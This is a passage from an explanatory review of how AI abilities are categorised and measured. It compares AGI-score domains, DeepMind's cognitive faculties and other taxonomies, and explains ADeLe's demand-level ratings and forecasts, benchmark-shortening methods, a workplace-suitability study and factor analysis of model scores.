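| Hernández-Orallo | 14 | human and animal psychology, AI research | benchmarks and job tasks | argument that a system could have one ability without the other |
| OECD indicators | 9 | expert groups | the current state of AI, on five levels | expert judgement |

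The lists classify some of the same abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues make working memory a whole domain, and they count a model's context window (the text it can take in at once) as working memory. DeepMind puts working memory under executive functions, on the grounds that it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Hernández-Orallo's memory category covers long-term and episodic memory, with no mention of working memory. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, falls under reasoning for Hendrycks and colleagues and makes up 2% of their AGI score. DeepMind treats it as part of social cognition, and Hernández-Orallo makes it the core of a separate ability. An evaluator who counted tests of "memory" or "reasoning" would get different totals from each list.

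### How performance becomes a score

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they don't supply a fixed dataset. People can mark a system by hand with the best tests available, so different graders may reach different totals. The total also doesn't show where a system is weak. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and none for storing new long-term memories. A system could score 90% overall and still be useless for many purposes because it forgets everything, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile.

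In DeepMind's procedure, evaluators first run a system on tasks for each faculty, ideally unpublished ones. They then give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms on each faculty. The paper illustrates this with three hypothetical systems and doesn't score a real one.

Percentiles put different tests on a common scale, which AI evaluation needs because, as Hernández-Orallo points out, one can't average 90% on an image-recognition benchmark with 72% on a language benchmark and 570 points in Pac-Man. But he also warns that a percentile depends on how much people differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nearly everyone scores between 97% and 100% on an easy task, while scores on a hard task range from 20% to 90%. A system that scores 95% on the easy task and 60% on the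 hard one would land near the bottom of the human sample on the first and might land in the middle on the second. Its profile would show a serious weakness on the easy task, where it got almost everything right.

In one project that used his own list of 14 abilities, researchers asked experts which abilities each AI benchmark involved, allowing several per benchmark, and did the same for tasks people do at work. They then counted papers and articles about each benchmark instead of using AI systems' scores. This showed which abilities were getting attention from researchers, but not how good AI was at them.

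Evaluators also have to decide whether a system may use its tools. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, with any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that if a system can search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a workaround that hides poor memory. The same product could therefore look strong or weak on "memory" depending on whether tools are allowed, even if evaluators define memory the same way.

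### A crosswalk for metacognition

Metacognition is a useful example of a category that is hard to place in a crosswalk, which is a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind divide metacognition into three parts: knowledge of one's own abilities and limits, monitoring (such as judging how likely an answer is to be right) and control (such as changing strategy after a mistake). But they say that this self-knowledge could count as world knowledge, which they file under memory, and that psychologists sometimes treat control as an executive function.

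ADeLe, a method for rating test items by the abilities they require, splits metacognition into several scales. Fang and colleagues put metacognition in the highest layer of their taxonomy for AI evaluation, whereas DeepMind counts it as a basic building block.

| List | Nearest category | Match with DeepMind's metacognition |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Orallo | metacognition and confidence assessment | narrower: judging one's own abilities and chances, but not acting on the judgement |
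| OECD indicators | metacognition and critical thinking | mixed with a second ability |
| ADeLe | several scales | one category to many |
| Fang and colleagues | part of the highest layer | similar name, different place in the structure |
| CHC theory | none | no match |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | avoiding hallucinations, 4% of the total | indirect |

None of McGrew's 16 broad abilities is metacognition, probably because intelligence tests mark people's answers and rarely measure how confident people are in them. The AGI score draws on McGrew's list and also leaves out metacognition. Its closest category is avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero.

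It would be tempting to copy that score into the metacognition column, but it measures something else. Imagine two systems that answer the same 100 factual questions and state their confidence in each answer:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 60 |
| Confidence when right | 90% | 95% |
| Confidence when wrong | 90% | 5% |

System A makes fewer false statements, so it does better on hallucinations. System B is much better at recognising its own mistakes. Using the hallucination score to judge which system can tell when to ask for help would rank them in the wrong order.

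Choosing a proper test of confidence doesn't fully solve the problem either. A common measure of calibration groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap is zero for A and five percentage points for B, so A scores better, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which ten answers to check. A crosswalk would need to record which measure a score came from, much as contributors to the Cognitive Atlas are asked to name a contrast.

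Averaging scores also loses information. Suppose a system is at the 90th percentile for monitoring and the 30th for control, and someone reports only the average, 60. The score for Hernández-Orallo's narrower category should be close to 90, but nobody can recover that from the average. Converting an expert's "level 2" into a percentile also requires new data.

Matching names can hide differences as well. *AwarenessBench* (2026) also has three parts to metacognition, but in its monitoring test, a model has to explain how it reached a correct answer, including which information mattered. A model could be good at this and bad at estimating its chances of being right. A crosswalk that lists both kinds of test under one heading still works reasonably well for finding existing tests, but it shouldn't be used to convert scores unless someone has tested the same systems under both schemes.

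### Is speed an ability?

Speed is a domain in the AGI score, with ten tests worth a point each, including reading, simple arithmetic, reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got three points. DeepMind leaves speed out of its ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but recommends measuring speed for all ten. Hernández-Orallo also leaves it out, because he regards processing speed as a factor that emerges from the statistics and not as a proper ability.

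The human data explain some of this disagreement. Psychologists always measure a person's mind together with the speed of their brain, because nobody can move a mind to a faster brain. But an AI company can run the same model on faster chips, which could raise the model's AGI score without changing its answers.

Dropping speed from the published scores and rescaling the remaining 90 points to 100 raises GPT-5 from 57% to 60% and leaves GPT-4 at about 27%. Whether to count speed would matter more for a very capable but slow system. It could outperform the human sample on all ten of DeepMind's faculties and still score below 100%, and so fall short of AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

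### The case for human categories, and the case against

A list taken from human psychology includes abilities that benchmark designers might otherwise neglect. A perfect score in mathematics, for example, would not lead anyone to ask whether GPT-5 could remember yesterday's conversation. When DeepMind checked how well existing benchmarks covered its list, it found large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

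Borrowed categories also make it harder for evaluators to cheat. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that evaluators who fix their set of categories in advance can't quietly narrow it after seeing which tests a system fails. They can still choose the tests and the weights, so the paper calls for disclosure of those choices. The 50% ceiling in LAPITHS shows why that disclosure is needed.

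A human baseline such as "better than 80% of adults" is meaningful only if adults can take the same test as the AI system, and psychologists have spent decades finding out what such tests measure in people.

The tests may not measure the same thing in machines as in humans. Hernández-Orallo argues that human taxonomies may group quite different abilities only because they occur together in humans, and may separate similar ones because humans use different parts of the brain for them.

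CHC theory puts all reading and writing skills into one broad ability, which makes sense for people, since children learn their letters before they write essays. In the AGI scores, however, GPT-4 got full marks for writing and zero for letters, a category with questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r". Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters, so they can write well without being good at spelling. A high score for "reading and writing" would have been a poor guide to how GPT-4 handled letters.

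Hernández-Orallo also objects that human tests lack measurement invariance outside the human population, which means that the same score may not indicate the same level of ability in an AI system as in a person. His main example is IQ tests. AI researchers built systems that excelled at particular IQ tests but could do nothing else, so the scores were not evidence of general intelligence. This is less of a worry now that a single model can take tests across most of the ten domains. But models can be trained on material that resembles the tests, and the GPT-4 example suggests that the objection still applies to general models.

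AI systems may also have abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving the world by LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers, and generating images directly. They added "text perception" to their list because language models take in text without having to see or hear it. They also think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out to be irrelevant to AI.

Their main reply to such objections is that the faculties describe what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. For example, the memory category doesn't distinguish short-term from long-term memory, since those are mechanisms of the human brain. It covers only how much information a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately, so it would still apply to a system that passed a memory test by using a database.

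This is a good answer to the objection that the list assumes AI systems have brain-like parts, but DeepMind doesn't apply the principle consistently. Burnell and colleagues say that automatic pattern matching typically wouldn't count as reasoning, but that depends on how a system gets its answer. They define attention as focusing "cognitive resources", which is also hard to observe from outside.

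The reply also doesn't show that the tasks within a faculty measure a common ability. If models that are good at ignoring distractions are no better than others at noticing unexpected changes, an average "attention" score will be a poor predictor of performance on a new attention task. Evaluators can check this by giving many systems many tasks. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice. Until they do, evaluators can reasonably use the human list to choose what to test, but its value for predicting performance is doubtful.

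### Tests for the DeepMind framework

*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition to build the missing tests. DeepMind ran it with the data-science platform Kaggle and accepted benchmarks for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition from 17 March to 16 April 2026. The prize pool was $200,000, half for the best entries in each category and half for four grand prizes.

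*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece from nocode.tech, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports that online commenters dismissed another winner as obviously AI-generated. Neither the comments nor the prize shows how good that benchmark is, which would require checking what it measures.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) covers all five faculties with 524 items in six tasks, one of which its designers developed during the competition. In that task, a model first chooses whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline. A right answer without a hint earns full credit, a wrong one earns nothing, and declining earns a quarter of full credit. Leaving hints aside, a model that maximises its expected credit should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 25%. Its choices therefore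 give some indication of its confidence without requiring it to state a number. They could also reflect how it handles risk, and the designers say that the task isn't a complete measure of this aspect of metacognition.

Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, consists of simple turn-based games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of its two designers, describes farm games in which a player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. The model called this a critical mistake but kept building.

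The designer interprets such failures as a sunk-cost error or an inability to switch plans, but poor arithmetic or a misunderstanding of the rules could also explain them. A version of the game with a fixed goal would help separate these explanations. If a model won that version but lost the original, that would suggest it has trouble switching plans.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry for executive functions, an "Optimizer Benchmark". Anyone who wants to pool its scores with those from Turn Bench should first check whether the same models do well on both. Turn Bench's designer doubts that doing well at the games predicts much about real work, and finds it "weird" to describe language models as having cognitive abilities at all.

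Turn Bench also shows how much work it will take to build the human baseline. Five people tried its battle games, in which a player has to discover which creatures beat which, and all five found the games quite easy. With a sample of five, a percentile can only move in steps of 20 points. If nearly everyone in a larger sample won every game, a model that lost one game in twenty and a model that lost them all would both rank near the bottom.

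## Can labelling each test item by the abilities it demands predict results?

Labelling test items by the abilities they demand predicts results fairly well, at least for written questions with clear answers and for language models up to about the start of 2025. The main evidence comes from ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), a method introduced in the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2026. Unlike the lists in the previous section, which mostly describe whole tests or whole AI systems, ADeLe gives each item a number for how much of each ability it demands. If these demand levels are accurate, they should help predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly.

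### From a question to 19 numbers

Zhou and colleagues started from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's list of 14 abilities. They kept seven that apply to written tasks and split some of these, for example into logical and quantitative reasoning, to get 11 ability scales. Five more scales cover knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday facts. The last two scales measure what makes a question harder without requiring any particular ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared in books or online, and volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it. A question with ten easy sums, all of which have to be right, is high in volume but low in quantitative reasoning.

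Each scale has a rubric that describes every level from 0 (not required at all) to 5 and above, with three example questions per level. To make levels comparable across scales, the researchers used the rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*. Nearly everyone can answer a question at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

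OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. A person takes 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so doing this by hand would take about 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

To check GPT-4o's work, five of the researchers rated 50 items per scale themselves, three people to an item, and settled larger disagreements in a meeting. They measured agreement with an index:

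agreement = 1 − (variance of the actual ratings ÷ variance of random ratings)

GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.86 and was never below 0.75. Scores above 0.7 conventionally count as good, but a high score doesn't require exact agreement. Random ratings from 0 to 5 have a variance of about 2.9, so by the usual formula two raters who differed by exactly one level on every item would still score 0.83. It is safer to treat the ratings as accurate to within about one level.

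### From results to an ability score

Zhou and colleagues gave all the items to 15 models: six from OpenAI, five Llama models from Meta, and four Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. For each model and each scale, they plotted the share of right answers against the demand level.

They couldn't use every item for every plot. A question rated 2 for logical reasoning and 5 for knowledge of natural sciences would make a model look bad at easy reasoning when it had merely forgotten some chemistry. So at level *l* of a scale, they used only items rated *l* on that scale and no higher than *l* on any other. They then fitted a falling S-shaped curve:

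P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*s* × (*d* − *θ*)))

Here *d* is the demand level, *s* is how steeply the curve falls, and *θ*, the model's ability score, is the demand level at which the model has an even chance of success.

Suppose a model answers 95%, 86%, 65%, 35% and 14% of items correctly at levels 1 to 5 of quantitative reasoning. A curve with *θ* = 3.5 and *s* = 1.2 fits these numbers. At level 3, for example, it gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.6)) = 65%. The model's ability is 3.5, which means that it gets about half of the items right at that level and still misses some easier ones. Zhou and colleagues define ability slightly differently, as the area under the curve from zero upwards, ln(1 + e^(*sθ*)) ÷ *s*, which is 3.51 here. The two definitions differ much only for very weak models, because *θ* could be negative but the area can't.

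An ability score has an advantage over a percentage because it doesn't depend on how many items the test has at each level. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama model in the study, got 62% of the items in its natural-sciences plot right and had an ability score of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each level-5 item to the test would lower its average to below 40%, but the share it got right at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability score. The score also doesn't depend on which other models were in the study, unlike scores from factor analysis or the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single overall score computed from many models' results.

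The resulting profiles look sensible. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, did better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at picking out relevant information. More surprisingly, they also did better at questions about what other people think, though that result rests on only about 300 items.

### Forecasting a single answer

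Most questions need several abilities at once, so one curve isn't enough to forecast whether a model will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model using a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts an item by a series of yes-or-no tests on its 19 numbers, such as whether quantitative reasoning is above 2, until the item lands in a small group of similar training items. The tree's forecast is the share of that group that the model got right, and the forest averages the forecasts of all its trees.

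To continue the invented example, take a question about how many millilitres of a diluted drug to give a child, with four options. Say its ratings are:

- quantitative reasoning 3
- knowledge of applied sciences 2
- verbal comprehension 2
- everything else 0 or 1
- unguessability 75%

The quantitative curve alone gives the model a 65% chance of answering correctly. Suppose the forest has just three trees. The first groups the question with 200 training items, of which the model got 140 right, or 70%. The other two trees give 60% and 74%. The forecast is the average of the three, 68%.

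The researchers scored these forecasts by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the brain-decoding studies. Here it shows how well the predictor separates items the model got right from items it got wrong. If the predictor gave chances of success of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three items the model got right, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it got wrong, there would be six ways to pair a right item with a wrong one. The right item has the higher chance in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

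Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, describes the result for GPT-4o and the largest Llama model as about 88% accuracy, which is a different measure from AUROC. GPT-4o got 71% of the items right, so a predictor that always predicted a correct answer would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

The table shows three tests of increasing difficulty. In the first, the predictor's training data includes other items from the same tasks. In the second, it includes no items from the task being tested, and in the third, it includes no items from the entire benchmark. The figures for the first two tests come from a 2026 write-up by the ADeLe Team, and those for the third come from the preprint.

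| Model | Items right | AUROC, seen tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks | AUROC, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10.2% | 0.786 | 0.757 | 0.694 |
| Davinci-002 | 15.7% | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.718 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.4% | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.826 |
| o1-mini | 77.0% | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.728 |
| o1 | 84.3% | 0.853 | 0.809 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.6% | 0.781 | 0.732 | 0.716 |
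| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.8% | 0.812 | 0.790 | 0.778 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 46.3% | 0.818 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 64.5% | 0.860 | 0.834 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.3% | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 35.3% | 0.781 | 0.758 | 0.705 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 0.813 | 0.789 | 0.676 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 69.8% | 0.828 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 74.8% | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.703 |

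The second test is easier than it sounds because one of the 20 benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, counts as 14 tasks, one for each subject area. A predictor that had not been trained on the physics questions could still have learned from the chemistry questions. The third test is closer to predicting performance on a truly new kind of work. The forecasts for GPT-4o and the larger Llama models remained good in that test, but the scores of the forecasts for the reasoning models fell to around 0.7.

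Zhou and colleagues compared their predictor with two others that worked from the text of the question. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to guess whether the tested model would succeed. The other was a random forest that used word embeddings, averaged over the question. These are the average AUROCs, with more weight on the more accurate models:

| Predictor | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
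|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the labels predicted results no better than a Llama model fine-tuned on the question text. They did better than Llama as the tasks became less familiar, which is where a general vocabulary should help. On unseen benchmarks, forecast success rates differed from actual ones by an average of about 4 percentage points with demand levels and 12 with the fine-tuned model. Once the ratings exist, the random forest takes four seconds to train for each model evaluated, while fine-tuning Llama took about 300 hours on a graphics processor.

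The baselines are not very strong, however. Averaged word embeddings ignore word order, and the fine-tuned Llama is a much weaker model than GPT-4o, which processed every question 18 times to rate it. Some of the advantage may come from GPT-4o's general ability to judge difficulty rather than from the division into 18 scales.

### Do benchmarks demand what their makers claim?

Demand levels can also serve as a check on construct validity. Zhou and colleagues want two things from a benchmark. Its items should cover a good range of levels on every ability that it claims to measure (they call this sensitivity), and they should not vary widely on other abilities (specificity). The ADeLe Team applied this check to 14 of the 20 benchmarks and gave each a percentage. The percentages fit a simple rule:

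validity = abilities both claimed and measured ÷ abilities claimed, measured or both

Koyejo and Poldrack scored their brain decoder the same way. For SciBench, a set of university science problems, two of the five abilities in total are both claimed and measured, so its validity is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%.

| Benchmark | What it claims to measure | Both ÷ total | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | scientific problem-solving | 2 ÷ 5 | 40% |
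| Omni-Math | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | 2 ÷ 6 | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench | understanding and designing molecules and reactions | 2 ÷ 8 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 1 ÷ 6 | 17% |
| Math (LiveBench) | mathematics | 1 ÷ 6 | 17% |
| Civil Service Exam | logical reasoning | 0 ÷ 3 | 0% |
| Data Analysis (LiveBench) | data analysis | 0 ÷ 4 | 0% |
| LSAT | analytical and logical reasoning, reading | 0 ÷ 6 | 0% |
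| MedCalcBench | medical knowledge, finding patient details, arithmetic | 0 ÷ 4 | 0% |
| MenatQA | reasoning about time | 0 ÷ 2 | 0% |
| Reasoning (LiveBench) | logical and spatial reasoning | 0 ÷ 4 | 0% |
| SAT | critical thinking, problem-solving, analysis | 0 ÷ 2 | 0% |
| TempReason | reasoning about time | 0 ÷ 2 | 0% |
| TimeQA | reasoning about time | 0 ÷ 2 | 0% |

The nine zeros out of 14 don't mean that the items have nothing to do with the claimed abilities. If every question in a test required logical reasoning at level 3, the test would separate models above that level from models below it, but it would fail the check because its levels don't vary. The check also depends on how someone translates a phrase like "data analysis" into ADeLe's scales. For the SAT, the two abilities are metacognition (the scale group that includes critical thinking) and atypicality. Nobody designs a school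 exam to measure atypicality, so it's not surprising that the two lists don't overlap.

The more useful finding is that tests with the same label can differ widely in what they demand. According to Microsoft, benchmarks that claim to measure "reasoning" range from basic problem-solving to mixtures of advanced logic, abstraction and specialist knowledge, and a single model can score above 90% on the undemanding ones and below 15% on the demanding ones. People who cite the easy tests to argue that AI can reason, or the hard ones to argue that it can't, are committing the jingle fallacy, which is to assume that things with the same name are the same. They can see how the tests differ by comparing their demand levels.

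### Using the labels to shorten a test

Other researchers have already found a use for the rubrics. Running a large model on a full set of benchmarks can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so evaluators want to run it on a few items and estimate its results on the rest. Earlier methods chose those items using data on which questions previous models got right. One of them, tinyBenchmarks, needed the results of 319 models on the full set, which nobody has for a new benchmark.

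In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) chose the items by their demand levels instead. They had GPT-4o rate every item on 16 of the scales, grouped items with similar ratings, and picked one item from each group. They then combined two estimates of the full score. The first is the average of the model's results on the chosen items, weighted by group size. If the model gets the item from a group of 300 right and the item from a group of 100 wrong, the estimate is 75%. For the second, they fitted a curve for each scale, as ADeLe does, and used the curves to predict the model's results on the items it didn't take.

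With 0.25% of the items in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks, the estimates were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. With 2% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they were off by 2.9 points. Such estimates are accurate enough to follow a model's progress during training, but not to rank two models a couple of points apart. Preparing the subset took less than one-eighteenth of the computation that earlier methods needed. A cheaper version replaces GPT-4o with a small network trained to imitate its ratings, and it labelled the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes.

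This shows that the ratings carry over to benchmarks that ADeLe's designers didn't choose. It is weaker evidence for the categories, because grouping works as long as similar items get similar numbers, whatever the scales are called.

### Using a different set of abilities for office work

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) borrowed the method but used their own list of 18 capabilities from cognitive science, including working memory, planning, theory of mind and object permanence (knowing that things continue to exist when out of sight). Two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rated almost 20,000 items from existing benchmarks.

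The researchers dropped two capabilities because the two models' ratings didn't match, and merged the other 16 into eight because items that demanded one usually demanded others too. They then estimated profiles for six AI systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI.

For this they needed a rule for how abilities combine. Suppose that a system is 2 points above what an item demands on one ability and 1 point below on another. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, one could average the two margins to get +0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of success. If the weakest ability decides, the margin is −1 and the chance is 27%. Prunty and colleagues used a compromise that leans towards the weakest ability:

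combined margin = −ln(average of e^(−margin))

In this case the rule gives −0.36, or a 41% chance, leaving out a constant that they add for all systems. They chose this rule because it best recovered the profiles of 20 simulated systems. But they generated the simulated data with the same rule, so this doesn't show that real models work that way. ADeLe's random forest avoids the problem by learning from real results how the demands combine.

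To find out what work requires, they surveyed employees in six kinds of job and kept 410 responses. Each person picked the five most important activities in their job, then chose five capabilities for each activity and divided 100 points among those capabilities. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability estimates (on a logarithmic scale), weighted by these points. If an activity were weighted 50% language, 30% planning and 20% factual memory, a system with estimates of 4, 2 and 5 would get 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.6.

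Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second for all 18 activities. The researchers explain that nearly every activity put a lot of weight on the same few capabilities, such as planning, memory and language. An employer choosing systems for different jobs would have learned little more from these results than from an overall ranking. The profiles did show that the two leading systems owed their advantage mainly to planning and cognitive control, and much less to knowledge or language, which an overall ranking would not show.

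The suitability scores are also not forecasts. Employees said how important each capability was rather than how much of it the work demanded. Scheduling for a hospital and scheduling for a dentist might both be mostly planning, but the hospital's schedule needs far more of it. Prunty and colleagues say the scores can only suggest where to run a trial, and they did not compare the scores with how well the systems did the work.

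### A language model marks the difficulty of tests for language models

It is somewhat circular to have GPT-4o rate how demanding each question is and then use its ratings to evaluate language models, including GPT-4o itself. Prunty and colleagues reply that the labelling model only applies a rubric written by human experts, and that other studies have found language models good at this. They consider this a partial answer.

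ADeLe predicted GPT-4o's results better than any other model's, but GPT-4o's results seem to be easy to predict in general. The two baseline predictors, which didn't use ADeLe's ratings, also did best on GPT-4o when the tasks were familiar. ADeLe did almost as well on the largest Llama model.

A subtler problem is that the language model rating the questions may share blind spots with the models being tested. It might rate a question about the letters in a word as trivial, for example, yet GPT-4 was bad at such questions. Mistakes like this would make the forecasts worse, so they can't explain why the forecasts succeed. They could still distort the ability profiles, because a model that failed mislabelled questions would look weak in the wrong category.

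GPT-4o also helped choose the test items, which may have made the results look better than they should. Zhou and colleagues removed about 16% of the original items because GPT-4o judged them to be ambiguous or subjective, or to have a wrong answer in the key. A researcher checked 50 items whose key GPT-4o had called wrong, and agreed in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and couldn't tell in the other 62%. Some of the undecided items may have been too hard for GPT-4o. The researchers later dropped another 12% because two grading models didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. The published accuracy therefore applies to questions that are clearer and easier to grade than many that people ask.

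The best evidence on whether the ratings depend on the rater comes from the workplace study, since it used models from two companies. The correlation between their rankings of the items was 0.81 for theory of mind, 0.39 for working memory and only 0.09 for attention. Yet even for attention, the two ratings were within one level of each other on 79% of items. Most items in such a collection have similar levels, so two raters can be close together almost everywhere and still disagree completely about which items demand more. This is a reason to want rank correlations for ADeLe's scales as well as its agreement index. (One passage in the preprint calls the same agreement figures correlations, but the methods section calculates them with the index.)

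### Overlapping scales

If two scales always rise and fall together, nobody can tell which of them made a model fail. Most pairs of scales had low or moderate correlations across ADeLe's items. Two pairs exceeded 0.8: "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction" with metacognition, and the same scale with logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues argue that the scales are still distinct, because even a correlation of 0.8 leaves room for items that are high on one scale and low on the other.

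That is true, but it doesn't help much if the battery contains few such items. Consider a question rated 4 for both logical reasoning and knowledge of law. It passes the filter for both curves, because the filter only removes items that demand more of another ability. If a model fails the question because it doesn't know the law, its logical-reasoning score drops too. Zhou and colleagues concede in the supplement to their *Nature* paper that the curves depend on how the scales correlate in the battery. So adding more copies of the hard items doesn't change an ability score, but replacing them with equally hard items that demand a different mixture of abilities could.

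Writing questions that each test mainly one ability would help separate overlapping capabilities. Prunty and colleagues merged those capabilities instead, which more accurately reflects what the data can separate but loses detail. Their category of "information integration and control" combines working memory, metacognition, cognitive flexibility and pattern recognition, so a developer would learn little from a low score about what to fix.

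### Older models and easy questions

The strongest model in ADeLe's published table, o1, got 84% of the items right, and there are few items at level 5 or above to test it with. When a model still succeeds on most of the hardest items, its curve never falls to 50% within the range of the data. ADeLe therefore assumes that every model would fail at an imaginary level 20, and gives this point half of the total weight when fitting the curve. The assumption has little effect on the ability scores of weak models but heavily influences those of strong ones.

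The drop in AUROC for the reasoning models on unseen benchmarks probably has at least partly the same cause. Zhou and colleagues blame the shortage of very hard items and gaps in the combinations of demands that the 20 benchmarks cover. They hypothesise that better coverage would bring accuracy on new benchmarks up to the level for familiar tasks.

They have a plan to extend the scales without relabelling every item. A second rubric would relabel only the items now at level 5 or above, spreading them over levels 5 to 10. In 2026 the ADeLe Team was still describing version 1.0, and it acknowledged that much more powerful models and agents had appeared since the preprint. It invited other researchers to help define new versions, including scales for propensities. The workplace study covers newer models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its questions have the same problem. No item reached level 5 on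 any of its eight merged capabilities, and few reached level 4. Both studies also test models on written questions, whereas much of what AI agents now do involves tools and long tasks.

### Does it matter which list one starts from?

The ADeLe Team compares its 18 scales with the OECD's indicators and writes that "the initial choice is not that relevant provided you build predictive models". On this view, one can start from any reasonable list and use the forecasts to decide which scales to keep for a given model and set of tasks.

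For forecasting, the evidence mostly supports this. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues picked the six most informative of the 19 numbers:

- knowing what one knows and doesn't know
- unguessability
- knowledge of formal sciences
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- logical reasoning
- identifying relevant information

A predictor using only these six lost about 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC on average. For o1 on unseen benchmarks, it reached 0.737, slightly higher than the 0.710 the preprint reports for all 19. Atypicality, volume and unguessability predicted results fairly well on their own, although none of them is an ability. If so many of the scales can be dropped with little loss, a different list could easily predict results about as well.

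Good forecasts can't show that a list names abilities correctly, because they test only the numbers. If someone swapped the names "logical reasoning" and "knowledge of formal sciences" throughout the data, every forecast would stay the same, but any explanation of a model's failures that cited either ability would be wrong. To test the names, evaluators would need something like the psychologists' contrasts, using pairs of questions that match on everything except, say, the logical reasoning they demand. A model with a low score for logical reasoning should do much worse on the harder question of each pair, and a model with a high score should not.

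The choice of scales also affects whether two groups can compare results. If each group keeps the scales that best predict its own models' results, the groups will have different profiles and no common index. This has already begun to happen. ADeLe has three scales for metacognition, while the workplace study has one, which it merges with three other capabilities. Both methods may forecast well, but their metacognition scores are not interchangeable.

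## Should the categories be derived from the scores instead?

Test scores are more useful for checking a list of abilities than for producing one. Since 2023, researchers have tried to derive the categories from language models' scores, using the method that psychologists used to build Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They have reported between one and eight abilities. Nearly all of them found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. They disagree about what other patterns the data contain, and their findings depend on which models and tests they include.

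### Factor analysis with four benchmarks

Suppose four companies each have an old model and a new one, and all eight models are tested on the same four benchmarks. Each new model scores exactly 20 points higher than its predecessor on each one.

| Model | Trivia | Law | Algebra | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old A | 68 | 64 | 68 | 64 |
| Old B | 64 | 68 | 52 | 56 |
| Old C | 52 | 56 | 64 | 68 |
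| Old D | 56 | 52 | 56 | 52 |
| New A | 88 | 84 | 88 | 84 |
| New B | 84 | 88 | 72 | 76 |
| New C | 72 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
| New D | 76 | 72 | 76 | 72 |

Factor analysis starts with the correlation between each pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if the two columns have an exact increasing linear relation and 0 if they have no linear relation. Trivia and law have a correlation of 0.94, as do algebra and logic. The other four pairs have correlations of about 0.7.

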